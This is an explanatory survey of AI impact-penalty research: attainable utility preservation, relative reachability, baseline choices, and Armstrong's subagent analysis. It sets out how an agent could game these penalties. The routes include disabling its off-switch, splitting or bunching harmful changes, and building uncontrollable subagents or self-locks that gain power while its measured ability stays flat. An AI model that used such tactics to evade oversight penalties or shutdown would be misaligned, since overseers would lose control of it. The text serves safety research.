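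**Rescaling.** The same gain in attainable utility (AU) may require very different gains in power. Turner suggests that an agent might get from 50% to 90% of the maximum AU by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 90% to 99% probably involves taking power away from people. The old denominator makes this worse because it grows with the agent's AU, which lowers the penalty for agents that are already powerful.

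The figure of 99λ also holds only if the agent loses its chance to take over by doing nothing now. If it can start the takeover just as well on the next step, its AU already includes the takeover. If the AU is 1,000 now and waiting one step would reduce it to 990, the first step of the takeover has a penalty of only about 10/990, or 0.01.

Turner's new denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting, which is 10 in this example. The penalty rises to about 1, and the agent incurs it again on every step that advances the takeover. The same change helps with a shutdown that is still five minutes away, which barely affects a one-step comparison. If the agent would lose nothing by waiting, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

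The final formula penalises only increases in the agent's attainable utility (AU) for its own reward function R. An agent that wants R already has a reason not to reduce this AU, and some reductions are harmless, such as when it uses up a reward that it can collect only once or follows a cautious policy that earns less than the best one. The formula still penalises hiding from a shutdown, but it no longer protects the vase, which the original AUP penalty did by penalising a loss of ability.

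### The off-switch test

Turner tried the final formula in Correction, the gridworld in which the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two turns. The designers want the agent to leave the switch alone, even though it then can't reach its goal. For comparison, he used the simple AUP agent that has separate auxiliary goals and looks only one step ahead.

| Penalty | Values of λ at which the agent disables the switch |
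|---|---|
| Separate auxiliary goals | Up to 1 |
| Primary reward, increases only | Up to 0.125 |

With separate auxiliary goals, almost the whole penalty comes from finishing the level. Reaching the goal ends the level and reduces every auxiliary attainable utility (AU) to zero, which gives a penalty of about 1. The task reward is also 1, so finishing yields a net reward of about 1 − λ, and the agent will finish unless this is negative. Disabling the switch adds very little to the penalty. Above λ = 1, the agent leaves the switch alone only because it no longer gains anything by reaching the goal.

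With the final formula, finishing the level incurs no penalty. The penalty comes from following the best policy for R on the way there. A threshold of 0.125 would fit a route with about eight steps, each with a penalty of about 1.

The lower threshold is mildly encouraging, but the level doesn't distinguish a cautious agent from an idle one, since an agent that never does anything will also leave its off-switch alone. Krakovna proposed a better test, in which the agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. Designers would want some value of λ at which the agent delivers the strawberry without taking over. She suspected that Turner's agent would switch directly between doing nothing and taking over as λ changed, because its reward and its penalty are now opposed. Turner agreed that it was an open question whether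 the formula encourages mild policies in richer environments.

### Doing a task without getting better at it

Shah calculated how the final formula treats an agent that follows the best policy for R. He assumed a world without chance, a reward that depends only on the state, and some action that is always better than doing nothing. Every step of the best policy then has a penalty of 1/γ, whatever the task.

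Shah added up these penalties without discounting them and concluded that their total is infinite. With the same discount as the rewards, they total λ/(γ(1 − γ)), or about 101λ at γ = 0.99. If R lies between 0 and 1 on each step, the best policy's total discounted reward can't exceed 100. So when λ is 0.99 or higher, the agent does at least as well by doing nothing as by following the best policy, even if that policy gives it no power over anybody. Discounting makes the result less dramatic, but Shah's objection still holds, since the penalty should surely depend on whether the agent gains power.

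He also tried a constant in place of the denominator. If the world stands still whenever the agent does nothing, and the agent never chooses an action that leaves it worse off than that, its total score is the following, apart from a fixed amount:

```
sum over steps i of   γ^i · [ R(sᵢ) − k · V*(sᵢ) ]          with k = λ(1 − γ)/γ
```

The agent is penalised for being in any state from which it could collect a lot of R. A robot that has nearly reached its goal therefore gets a larger penalty than one on the far side of the room, though it is no more dangerous. Shah thought this penalty was closer to satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, or to quantilization, in which it picks at random from the better options in a trusted set. He would rather use one of those because they are simpler.

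The final formula also discourages ordinary planning. Suppose an agent can earn 1 on each of five steps by repeating an action that changes nothing else, or spend four steps preparing and earn 10 on the fifth. Repetition earns 5 with no penalty. Each preparatory step has a penalty of about 1 because it brings the larger reward closer, so the longer plan scores about 10 − 4λ. If λ is above 1.25, the agent repeats the simple action, even if the longer plan requires no extra resources. Turner conceded that using R as its own gauge probably isn't quite right in general.

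Turner still thought there was a sensible idea behind the formula. A factory owner could tell a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threaten to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because it lists what is forbidden, and even then he wasn't sure whether it ruled out repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours, or finding a better source of steel. He thought it was even harder to say what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and left them for later.

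Shah also argued that an agent with perfect foresight in a predictable world never finds itself more able than it expected to be. Turner answered that he meant power as people perceive it, roughly the opportunities that someone of human-level intelligence could notice and use. By that standard, an agent that acquires a lot of money gains power even if it always knew it would get the money. Shah responded that "be nice" would also be a solution if designers could robustly reward niceness as people perceive it. Turner later clarified that he was defending only the concept, and that if it is correct, people should be only slightly more optimistic about the formulas.

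The new denominator may create another incentive. If waiting would reduce the agent's future AU by 50, an action that raises it by 50 has a penalty of 1. If waiting would reduce it by 500, because a valuable opportunity is about to pass, the same action has a penalty of only 0.1. A commenter pointed out that an agent could exploit this by concentrating its opportunities into particular steps. For example, it might give up the chance to colonise distant galaxies if that reduced the penalty for gaining total control of the Milky Way. Turner thought that limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 might prevent this, since he expected reasonable plans to earn at least about a fifth of the maximum and to become worthwhile at a higher λ. He said he didn't know what would happen if reasonable plans earned very little.

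### Whose ability does it protect?

Krakovna's main objection was that designers add an impact penalty because the reward R is wrong, yet the repaired penalty measures only the agent's ability to achieve R. A penalty based on random goals at least has a chance of covering what people care about. In her example of a virus laboratory, the agent gets better at its task by reading biology textbooks, so the penalty discourages reading. The agent would receive no penalty for a pandemic that didn't help it design viruses.

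Turner responded that this kind of AUP is meant to keep the agent from gaining power so that people can look after their own values, rather than to preserve those values directly. Shah noted that people need to remain able to pursue their goals, but the penalty limits only the agent's ability to pursue a different one. The approach therefore requires that the agent's general power affect both abilities, so that keeping its AU for R low also leaves people free to act. Shah doubted that this would work unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

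SafeLife provides a small test of this idea for ordinary side effects. When Turner and colleagues used the task reward as the auxiliary reward, the agent earned about as much reward as PPO with no penalty and caused about as many side effects.

Their explanation was that changes in the agent's attainable utility for the task didn't correlate with its side effects. An agent that earns reward for grey cells can usually make them just as well after destroying a green pattern. Penalising only increases would hardly have helped, because destroying the pattern doesn't increase anything the penalty measures.

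Turner had expected his formula to do badly in SafeLife and called this kind of approach "wildly inappropriate" for such problems. He said the conjecture about power didn't apply because SafeLife has no other agents to take power from. People can affect a SafeLife level only through the agent, so an agent that preserves its own abilities preserves theirs. He worried much less about a superintelligent agent breaking vases, since it would know that doing so could get it into trouble with people who still had power over it.

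Krakovna found this unsatisfying. If somebody cares only about green patterns and can't make new ones, destroying them all takes away that person's ability to get what they want. By Turner's own definition this is a catastrophe, and the agent didn't have to seek power to cause it. Turner admitted that he didn't know exactly what separates worlds like SafeLife from worlds in which the conjecture applies.

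Turner did not think the final formula was safe enough for a highly capable AI, though he gave it some chance of working. The history of AUP encouraged him, because critics had repeatedly announced a fatal problem that turned out to be a fixable design choice. A commenter who had spent years building and breaking impact measures drew the opposite lesson, because people had repeatedly claimed to have a working measure that somebody later broke. Turner expected the next weakness to be in how the formula measures doing nothing.

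## Baselines, scaling and small steps

Two penalties can use the same auxiliary goals and still favour different plans, because designers have several ways of turning a change in ability into a number. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility (AU) as cases of one formula:

```
penalty = sum over goals x of   w(x) · f( V(x) at the baseline − V(x) here )
```

V(x) is how much of goal x the agent could still achieve. The function f turns the difference in V(x) into a penalty, for example by taking its absolute value or by counting only losses, and w(x) is the weight of each goal. Designers also choose the baseline and how much to discount later effects. Each of these choices can give a harmful plan a low penalty, and the usual fix often gives a different harmful plan a low penalty instead.

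### Sushi, vases and boxes

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small gridworlds. They combined them with AU, relative reachability and the older unreachability measure, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. For each combination they tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a grade the agent never saw. A combination therefore passed if any of the eight weights worked well. Outside a test, designers have no such grade to help them choose a weight.

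In the Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person while the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But an impact penalty with a starting-state baseline counts the meal as damage, because an eaten dish can't be put back on the belt. The agent therefore takes the dish away to stop the person from eating it, which researchers call interference.

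In the Vase test, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. With an inaction baseline, the penalty measures how far the world differs from one in which the agent never acted and the vase broke. The intact vase therefore adds to the penalty at every later step, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behaviour researchers call offsetting.

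In the Box test, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest route, which traps the box permanently in a corner, or a slightly longer one, which leaves the box where the agent can still move it. In the fourth test, the agent can disable its off-switch.

| Test | Bad behaviour | Combinations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Starting state with relative reachability or AU |
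| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt | Inaction with any discounted reachability measure, or with any measure that counts gains as well as losses |
| Box | Pushes the box into the corner | Unreachability with every baseline |
| Off-switch | Disables the switch | Inaction with relative reachability or AU, if only losses count |

Unreachability passes the Sushi test only because the agent can never return to the starting state, so its penalty is always at the maximum, whatever it does to the dish. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's safety research blog, compares this to a penalty on movement. The same flaw explains the failures in the Box test. Both ways of pushing the box are irreversible, so both get the full penalty of 1 and the agent takes the shorter route.

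AU with an inaction baseline, counting only losses, gave mixed results in the Vase test, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to training problems. Undiscounted relative reachability, also counting only losses, avoided offsetting because the agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt incurred no penalty and there was nothing to offset. But with this version, the agent disabled the off-switch. No combination the researchers ran on all four tests passed them all.

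The stepwise inaction baseline did best. With relative reachability or AU, it passed the first three tests, and Krakovna and colleagues left it out of the fourth only because their method of computing it didn't work there. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the full AUP agent, which uses this baseline, left its off-switch alone. With the starting-state baseline, Turner's agent disabled the switch but Krakovna's agent didn't, possibly because Krakovna's group picked the best of eight weights for each test, while Turner's used a default weight.

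### A harm that has become the default

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), later described a basic problem with the stepwise baseline in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. In the example, an agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road. Once the car has sped up, it keeps moving unless the agent brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light.

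Suppose the pedestrian's death would change the measured abilities by 10. When the agent speeds up, an inaction rollout predicts the collision, so the agent immediately receives a penalty of 10. At the light, the collision will happen if the agent does nothing, so driving on adds no further penalty. Braking adds a penalty of 10, because it changes the outcome by 10 and the penalty is on absolute change.

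| Plan | Penalty for speeding up | Penalty at the light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the red light | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop at the light, then drive on | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The agent stays parked if the penalty weight λ is high and runs the pedestrian over if it is low. Stopping for the pedestrian is never the best plan, because it takes longer than not stopping and has a larger penalty. If the penalty counted only losses, it would be the same whether or not the agent stopped, and the agent would still save time by not stopping. An inaction baseline works correctly here, because the pedestrian survives in the world where the agent never drove.

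The agent that stops and the agent that returns the vase to the belt are both undoing effects of their own earlier actions. Vika concludes in her post that offsetting is bad when the effect is part of the task and good when it isn't. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to.

The post's main fix is to use the inaction baseline, which allows offsetting, and to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done. If the agent received a reward at every step on which the vase was intact, it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task. Second, many tasks have no end point. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a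 new reason to avoid being switched off.

Another repair is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. This works only if rewards are rare, and after each restart the agent again has no reason to undo what it did before. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers letting the agent choose a plan for a fixed number of steps and comparing the whole plan with doing nothing for that long. The agent would then close the door, but it could undo good effects within the period, and the comparison would miss harm that arrived later. Naiff and Goel think this might be an acceptable compromise, because undoing something recent is usually less harmful than undoing something that people have since made plans around.

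Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to work out which effects follow from achieving the goal, and forbidding the agent from undoing those effects but no others. This would distinguish the vase case from the door case, but somebody has to supply the causal model, and the method is clear only for tasks with a definite goal state.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is reasonably safe, but an agent that does nothing while driving on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, since the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

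Inaction rollouts have a related fault. They simulate the agent taking one action and then stopping, so they treat a jump as though the agent will not try to land. Lindner and colleagues propose continuing the simulation with the agent's own policy instead. The prediction would then include the landing, but the penalty for an action would depend on what the agent would do next.

Designers could also replace the inaction baseline with a safe routine, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues think this would be hard to define without reference to a particular task. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner suggests using a less capable trained policy as the baseline. Such a policy might know enough to steer, but the more capable agent would incur no penalty for any harm that the weaker policy would also do.

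### Preferences that change with time

Stuart Armstrong commented on Vika's post that the stepwise penalty is also time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit what it can choose later. This is a weakness because such an agent can lose reward to other people or events without getting anything it values in return.

Suppose the auxiliary goal is to press a red button, and each step of delay reduces its value by a tenth. A robot seven steps from the button has an AU of about 0.48, and a robot three steps away has an AU of 0.73. If the robot's task takes it from seven steps away to three and back to seven, the changes in AU add up to about 0.50. Now suppose the robot can lock itself out of pressing the button for 15 steps. Its AU falls to 0.21, a change of 0.27, but for the rest of the trip its position doesn't affect how soon it could press the button.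 Locking itself out therefore lowers its total penalty, even though its task doesn't involve pressing the button.

A different baseline doesn't fix this. With a starting-state or inaction baseline, the robot would prefer a lock that kept its AU at 0.48 throughout the trip. The inconsistency comes from Q\*, which assumes the agent will make the best possible use of its later choices and so depends on which choices the agent leaves itself.

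A penalty on features of the world avoids this dependence because it doesn't refer to the agent's possible actions. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to track billions of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or a closing price on the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise any departure from their expected values. These quantities are hard to choose and weight. If the agent's work slightly disturbed the Earth's motion, the planets might be far from their expected positions in a billion years. A penalty based on displaced mass would then be far larger for that disturbance than for killing everyone.

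### One leap or a hundred steps

With a stepwise baseline, each change becomes part of the default as soon as it happens, so a plan's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for its steps. That total can depend on how the agent divides up the work. The table compares one change of 10 with a hundred changes of 0.1 in the same direction.

| Penalty for a change of size d | One change of 10 | A hundred changes of 0.1 |
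|---|---|---|
| d | 10 | 10 |
| d² | 100 | 1 |
| Only the part of d above 0.2 | 9.8 | 0 |
| √d | 3.2 | 31.6 |

A designer might square the changes because one disaster seems worse than many small disturbances. However, splitting a change into n equal steps divides the total squared penalty by n, so an agent can do the same damage with almost as small a penalty as it likes. Halving the length of each time step also halves the penalty for the same behaviour.

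An impact penalty that ignores changes below a threshold lets an agent avoid any penalty for harm, however large, by doing it gradually enough. Designers may still want a threshold because the agent's estimates of its own abilities contain errors, and without one the agent would be penalised for every footstep.

The square root has the opposite effect. It penalises one large change less than the same change made in small steps, so an agent seeking control of a factory would incur a smaller penalty by seizing it all at once than by acquiring it machine by machine. The gradual approach would give the factory's operators time to notice. Unreachability is a more extreme case, because it adds no penalty for damage after the first irreversible act. The last of Turner's formulas for using the primary reward as the gauge also favours large steps, since it gives every step of the best plan a penalty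 of about 1, however small the gain.

To stop the agent from splitting a change into small steps, designers can measure from a fixed baseline. After a hundred steps of 0.1, the world is 10 away from where it began, and a squared penalty is then 100 per step, the same as after a single step of 10. But the fixed baselines are the starting state, which brings back interference, and inaction throughout, which brings back offsetting.

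A linear penalty doesn't reward splitting, but it adds up movement in both directions. If opening a door changes the measured abilities by 1, closing it again costs another 1, and leaving it open is cheaper. Naiff and Goel report a way round this by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, who penalise the increase in distance from the baseline and credit the agent for any decrease. For a distance D and a discount factor γ, the terms for successive steps cancel:

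```
penalty at step t       =  γ · D(t+1) − D(t)

discounted total over T steps   =  γ^T · D(T)        if D(0) = 0
```

Closing the door now cancels the penalty for opening it, and the total penalty doesn't depend on how the agent divides up its work. But only the final state counts, so the agent isn't penalised for harm that leaves no trace in D by the end, such as a power cut that it reverses just before it finishes. The factor γ^T also lets the agent reduce the penalty for the same final damage by taking longer. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty after 500 steps is less than 1% of D.

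### Dividing by ability

When AUP's scale is the total of the no-op AUs, the weight on a raw change is λ divided by that total, so it shrinks as the agent becomes more able. With λ at 1, a gain of 10 adds a penalty of 0.5 if the total is 20, but only 0.05 if it is 200. The designers may still think they have fixed the strength of the penalty, because λ itself stays the same for a given implementation, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes.

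The division also makes a linear penalty depend on step size. Suppose the agent raises its ability from 20 to 200.

| Route from 20 to 200 | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| One leap of 180 | 9.0 |
| 18 steps of 10 | 2.55 |
| Very many tiny steps | 2.30 |

The last figure, 2.30, is the natural logarithm of 10, so every further tenfold increase adds another 2.30 to the total penalty, including one from 2,000 to 20,000. The agent's penalties may also fall without any action on its part. If the owners install better equipment, all the agent's attainable utilities rise, and so does the scale, which lowers the penalties.

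Krakovna and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests by dividing only by the number of auxiliary goals, which doesn't change. Their results therefore provide no evidence about the scaled version. With a constant scale, however, ordinary work by an able agent may shift its AUs by large amounts. Designers would then have to lower λ for the agent to do anything, which would also reduce the penalty for harmful changes.

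Dividing instead by the effect of a mild reference action makes the penalty depend on where the agent is. If the mild action is a single step forward, it might change the attainable utilities by 0.1 in an open yard but by 5 in a doorway that is about to lock. The same harmful change of 10 would then receive a penalty of 100 in the yard and 2 in the doorway, so an agent that could choose would cause the harm from the doorway.

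### Harm that arrives late

Krakovna and colleagues compare the world after an action with the world after inaction at every future step, but weight a difference k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k. Lasting damage that begins n steps after the action therefore gets a total weight of γ^n.

| Steps until the damage begins | Share of the full penalty at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
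| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A plan that gains reward now and does harm later therefore incurs a small penalty, and an agent choosing between two harmful plans has a reason to prefer the one whose harm comes later. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which treats everything up to that step equally but misses whatever comes after it.

If designers raise γ to 0.999, damage that begins after 1,000 steps still receives 37% of the full penalty. But the agent then has to predict much further ahead, and in a chaotic world every action eventually has enormous consequences. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which can affect the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds and so change who is born. Lindner and colleagues warn that in such a world all actions have large penalties. At most values of λ the agent does nothing, and when λ is low enough for it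 to act, the penalty no longer separates real harm from the chaotic effects of ordinary actions. The problem is worse for more capable agents because they can foresee more of the consequences.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing probabilities instead of two particular futures. The weather is hard to predict whether or not the agent acts, so the probability of rain next month is almost the same either way. Lindner and colleagues thought this was promising, but in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that used it. An agent could presumably still avoid such a penalty if the harm it did was at least as hard to foresee as the weather.

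Reachability includes a second discount, for the time the agent would need to reach a state. Without it, the measure depends only on whether the agent could ever reach the state, so reversible changes carry no penalty. An agent could scatter a library's books across a city without penalty because it could collect them again, even if it never will. With the discount, the agent receives some penalty for the delay. Neither version accounts for other drawbacks of reaching a state. Krakovna and colleagues note that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if the agent would lose a great deal of reward by taking that step.

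### Losses, gains or both

Designers also have to decide whether f should count losses of ability, gains, or both. The effects in this table are invented.

| Action | Change in the agent's AU | Losses only | Gains only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wreck a machine | −5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Avoid shutdown | +50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Repair a machine | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wreck somebody's machine and build itself another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

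A penalty on losses doesn't stop the agent from gaining power, and Naiff and Goel point out that power then weakens the penalty. A powerful agent has so many ways to achieve its goals that it can do a great deal of damage and still be able to achieve them all. A penalty on gains discourages the agent from gaining power but doesn't penalise ordinary breakage. AUP penalises both gains and losses, which covers the first two rows but also discourages the repair.

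None of the three detects the change in the last row, where a loss and a gain cancel within one goal. Cancellation between goals is easier to prevent, because f can be applied to each goal before the results are added. Krakovna and colleagues cite cancellation between goals as a reason not to penalise a fall in empowerment, a single measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, and it would not be penalised for the vase that was about to break.

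The direction of a change in ability is also not enough to tell whether the change is good for people. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The AI chooses the first because its waste has less mass, and changing the penalty's weight, λ, only affects whether the plant runs at all. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

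Designers could fix this within the formula by giving each effect a weight w(x) that reflects how much people care about it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback. In the chemical plant, a high enough weight on toxic waste would make the AI choose the other reaction. But Lindner and colleagues observe that designers would then have to get the values right for every state the agent might reach, and designers added the penalty because they couldn't do that with the reward.

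## Agents that restrict their own future choices

An AU describes what an agent could do if it tried, so an agent can keep its AU low by arranging in advance that it would achieve little if it tried, and still do a great deal. An example is the machine that would cap an agent's survival if the agent ever tried to survive. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes the general pattern behind such tricks. If a penalty depends on an agent's possible future actions, the agent can evade it by restricting those actions. Designers wanted the penalty to limit what the agent is able to do, but after the restriction it limits only what the agent does, and only in the respects they measure.

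### Walking past a red button

Armstrong's example is a gridworld in which a robot moves one square per turn. Its primary reward is 1 point when any robot first steps on a blue button to the east. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 point when any robot first steps on a red button, which is eight steps from where the robot starts. The robot can assemble a second robot, its subagent, from three parts lying beside it.

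With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's AU for the red button is 0.9^d when it stands d steps away, which gives 0.43 at eight steps, 0.66 at four and 0.90 at one. The short route to the blue button runs right beside the red one. Suppose for now that the penalty counts only increases in AU, measured against a world in which the robot never acts. At the square closest to the red button, the robot's AU has risen from 0.43 to 0.90, so the penalty is 0.47. The penalty also applies during the approach. If each step takes the robot one square closer, the penalties from seven steps away to one step away add up to 1.68 before discounting, which is more than the whole task is worth.

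At a high λ, the robot working alone takes a winding 28-turn corridor that never comes within eight steps of the red button. A subagent can walk the short route in 9 turns while the robot stays at home. The table assumes that building the subagent takes 5 turns, but using one is faster than the corridor whenever building it takes fewer than 19.

| Plan | Robot's highest AU for red | Penalty at that point | Turns to reach blue | Discounted task reward |
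|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walks the short route | 0.90 | 0.47 | About 9 | 0.39 |
| Robot takes the winding corridor | 0.43 | 0 | 28 | 0.05 |
| Robot builds a subagent and sends it | 0.43 | 0 | 14 | 0.23 |

When the subagent passes the red button, it could step onto the button in one move, so its own AU is 0.90. But the penalty includes only the ability of the robot that built the subagent, and that robot is still eight steps from the button. Calculating an AU means imagining that the robot switches to a different goal while the subagent's program stays fixed, even though the robot chose that program.

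This works only if the robot can't command the subagent. If the robot could tell it to go south at the right moment and it obeyed, the robot could have the red button pressed in one turn. Its own AU would then be 0.90, and the penalty would return. The robot therefore does best by building a machine that it can't control or call back, which is an undesirable incentive for a safety measure to create.

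Being near the red button does no harm in this world, but Armstrong's earlier post *Appendix* (2020) describes one with more at stake. Alcoves along a corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. Only a teleporting robot can reach the red button, so the AU for red measures how close the robot is to gaining that power. When the robot is two steps from a teleporter, this AU is 0.73, allowing one turn for the jump. Moving a step closer would raise it by 0.08, and moving a step away would lower it by 0.07. With a large λ, the robot zigzags along the corridor and always stays two steps from the nearest teleporter, as its designers hoped. If it can build a subagent, it stands still instead, and the subagent walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. The penalty stays at zero throughout, even though the subagent can now teleport anywhere.

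The agent can do this without a subagent. Armstrong points out that a robot could take the short route itself if it first made itself unable to turn while walking. A lock that holds the robot's AU constant, like the one that makes AUP time-inconsistent, also defeats a penalty on losses. For example, the robot could fit its legs with a lock it can't remove, which keeps them off the red button until the eighth turn after it sends a request. Its AU would then stay at 0.43 along the whole short route.

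### One step of inaction

The one-step comparison in the original AUP penalty is the weakest baseline against this trick. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, whatever the rest of the world is doing, so the penalty can apply while the robot builds the subagent, but once the subagent is running, the robot can avoid any further penalty by standing still.

Armstrong shows that the robot can avoid that penalty too. It programs the subagent to do nothing for its first two turns, after which the subagent can do anything, including press the red button. At every stage of the assembly, the robot's fastest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, and the two idle turns guarantee that the subagent won't be in its way. The robot's AU is therefore the same whether it adds the next part or pauses, so no step is penalised.

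Inaction rollouts make this harder, because the rollout that follows the subagent's activation also includes what the subagent does next. To avoid a penalty, the subagent has to preserve the robot's AU for as long as the robot does nothing. Since the robot will in fact do nothing, the subagent can't tell the real future from the simulated one and has to keep preserving the robot's AU. Armstrong first thought that the robot could release the subagent with a signal. The commenter Gurkenglas pointed out that the signal would itself incur a penalty, because a rollout that began after it would include the subagent acting without restriction.

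The protection fails if the designers use one policy for the comparison and another for the rollouts. If the robot walks in circles in the rollouts, for example, it can program the subagent to behave while the robot walks in circles and to act freely otherwise, then stand still. Armstrong advises using the same policy for both. The subagent can also evade a rollout of fixed length more crudely, by staying idle until the period the rollout covers has passed.

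### Inaction throughout

If the designers always compare the actual world with one in which the robot never acted, the penalty no longer falls to zero when the robot stands still. Some restrictions on the subagent then remain, and which ones remain depends on whether the penalty counts gains, losses or both.

With a penalty on gains, the subagent may stand next to the red button but may not press it. Suppose the button lies across the short route, and the robot programs the subagent to walk over it. The robot could now get the red reward by waiting, so its AU climbs towards 1 as the subagent approaches the button, and the robot incurs a penalty although it hasn't moved. To avoid this penalty, the subagent has to go round the button.

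Armstrong changes the auxiliary reward slightly to show how weak this restriction is. Suppose the reward arrives only if a robot spends an odd number of turns on the red button. The subagent can then cross the button by pausing there for one extra turn, which avoids the reward. The robot still can't go near the button, because its AU assumes that it would make the best possible use of it. The robot has to avoid becoming able to collect the reward, whereas the subagent only has to avoid collecting it. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of billions of quantities, a proposal Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions", imposes the same kind of restriction as the subagent's, which can protect the things on the list but doesn't limit power.

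A penalty on losses is harder to evade. In Armstrong's example, the robot starts 15 steps from the red button, with an AU of 0.21, and the spare parts don't include legs. If the robot gives its own legs to the subagent, it can't reach the button, so its AU falls to zero and it incurs a penalty of 0.21 on every later step. Programming the subagent to press the button doesn't help, because the button gives a reward only once and the AU is zero from then on. The robot can avoid the penalty only by building a subagent that obeys its orders. As long as the robot could order the subagent onto the red button in time, its AU doesn't fall, and it can send the subagent to the blue button instead. The robot and subagent together must therefore stay about as capable as the robot was alone.

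When the penalty counts both increases and decreases in attainable utility (AU), the robot needs a subagent that obeys slowly. If the subagent stands one step from the red button and waits seven turns before obeying an order, the robot's AU is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, the same as at the start. Armstrong compares this to carrying a bank card but very little cash. In the extreme version, the robot is sealed inside its own subagent, which is committed to obeying certain orders that the robot will never give. The subagent is in effect the original robot with fewer restrictions.

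| Penalty counts | One step of inaction, no rollouts | Inaction throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Subagent is free soon after activation | Subagent can gain power but can't collect the auxiliary reward; the robot mustn't be able to command it |
| Losses | Same | The robot must keep its old ability, if necessary through an obedient subagent |
| Both | Same | Subagent must obey, but slowly enough that the robot's ability doesn't rise |

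A subagent lets an agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but the penalty still restricts the agent from becoming weaker. That is the wrong restriction to be left with if the worry is about power. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a short summary of his results, Armstrong therefore thinks subagents undermine the spirit of attainable utility much more than that of relative reachability. Relative reachability is meant to keep an agent able to reach many states, and a subagent doesn't defeat that purpose.

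### A subagent or a boulder

The obvious fix is to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty. When the subagent is beside the red button, it could turn south, so the designers could count its attainable utility of 0.90 as well as the robot's 0.43.

Armstrong objects that nobody knows how to define a subagent in general. The robot doesn't have to build something that makes choices, because a brainless machine that only rolls forward would also reach the blue button, and so would a boulder pushed down the corridor. To calculate the boulder's AU for the red button, we would have to suppose that it decided to go south, which makes no sense. But the subagent has no more freedom than the boulder, because the laws of physics determine where both go, whether through a program or through momentum.

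A broader rule would count the abilities of everything in the world that can pursue a goal. That includes people, so a penalty on gains would give the robot a reason to stop them from getting better at things. A commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that any workable rule would have to resemble the ones people use to assign responsibility. For example, whether parents are to blame when their son breaks a vase depends on his age and much else. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a "red herring" in measuring impact.

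Another suggestion was to penalise the robot for creating a subagent without having to define one. An auxiliary goal would reward the robot for reaching any state except the one it was in before it built the subagent. If the robot does nothing, it stays in that state. If it activates a subagent, the rollout soon contains a different state, so the activation has a penalty. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answered that this still requires identifying a subagent, a problem he feels is unsolvable. The reply was that designers need to recognise only the starting state. That seems right, but almost any action leaves the starting state, so the goal doesn't single out subagents.

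Armstrong's other answer is stronger. A penalty for building a subagent deters the robot only if it exceeds the total penalty for doing the task without one. If the robot would incur 0.1 on each of 20 steps by doing the task itself, for a total of 2, then a single penalty of 0.5 for building a subagent would not deter it.

### Many goals at once

The gridworld has a single auxiliary goal, but a real penalty might have dozens. The subagent would have to keep the robot's AU constant for all of them, and Armstrong accepts that this is a lot of constraints. Flo, who summarised his argument for the Alignment Newsletter, suggested that building a powerful subagent might itself incur a large penalty. If the robot's AU for most goals depends on the specialised machines it could build, then using its parts for one general-purpose machine lowers many AUs at once, and the resulting penalty could rule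 the plan out.

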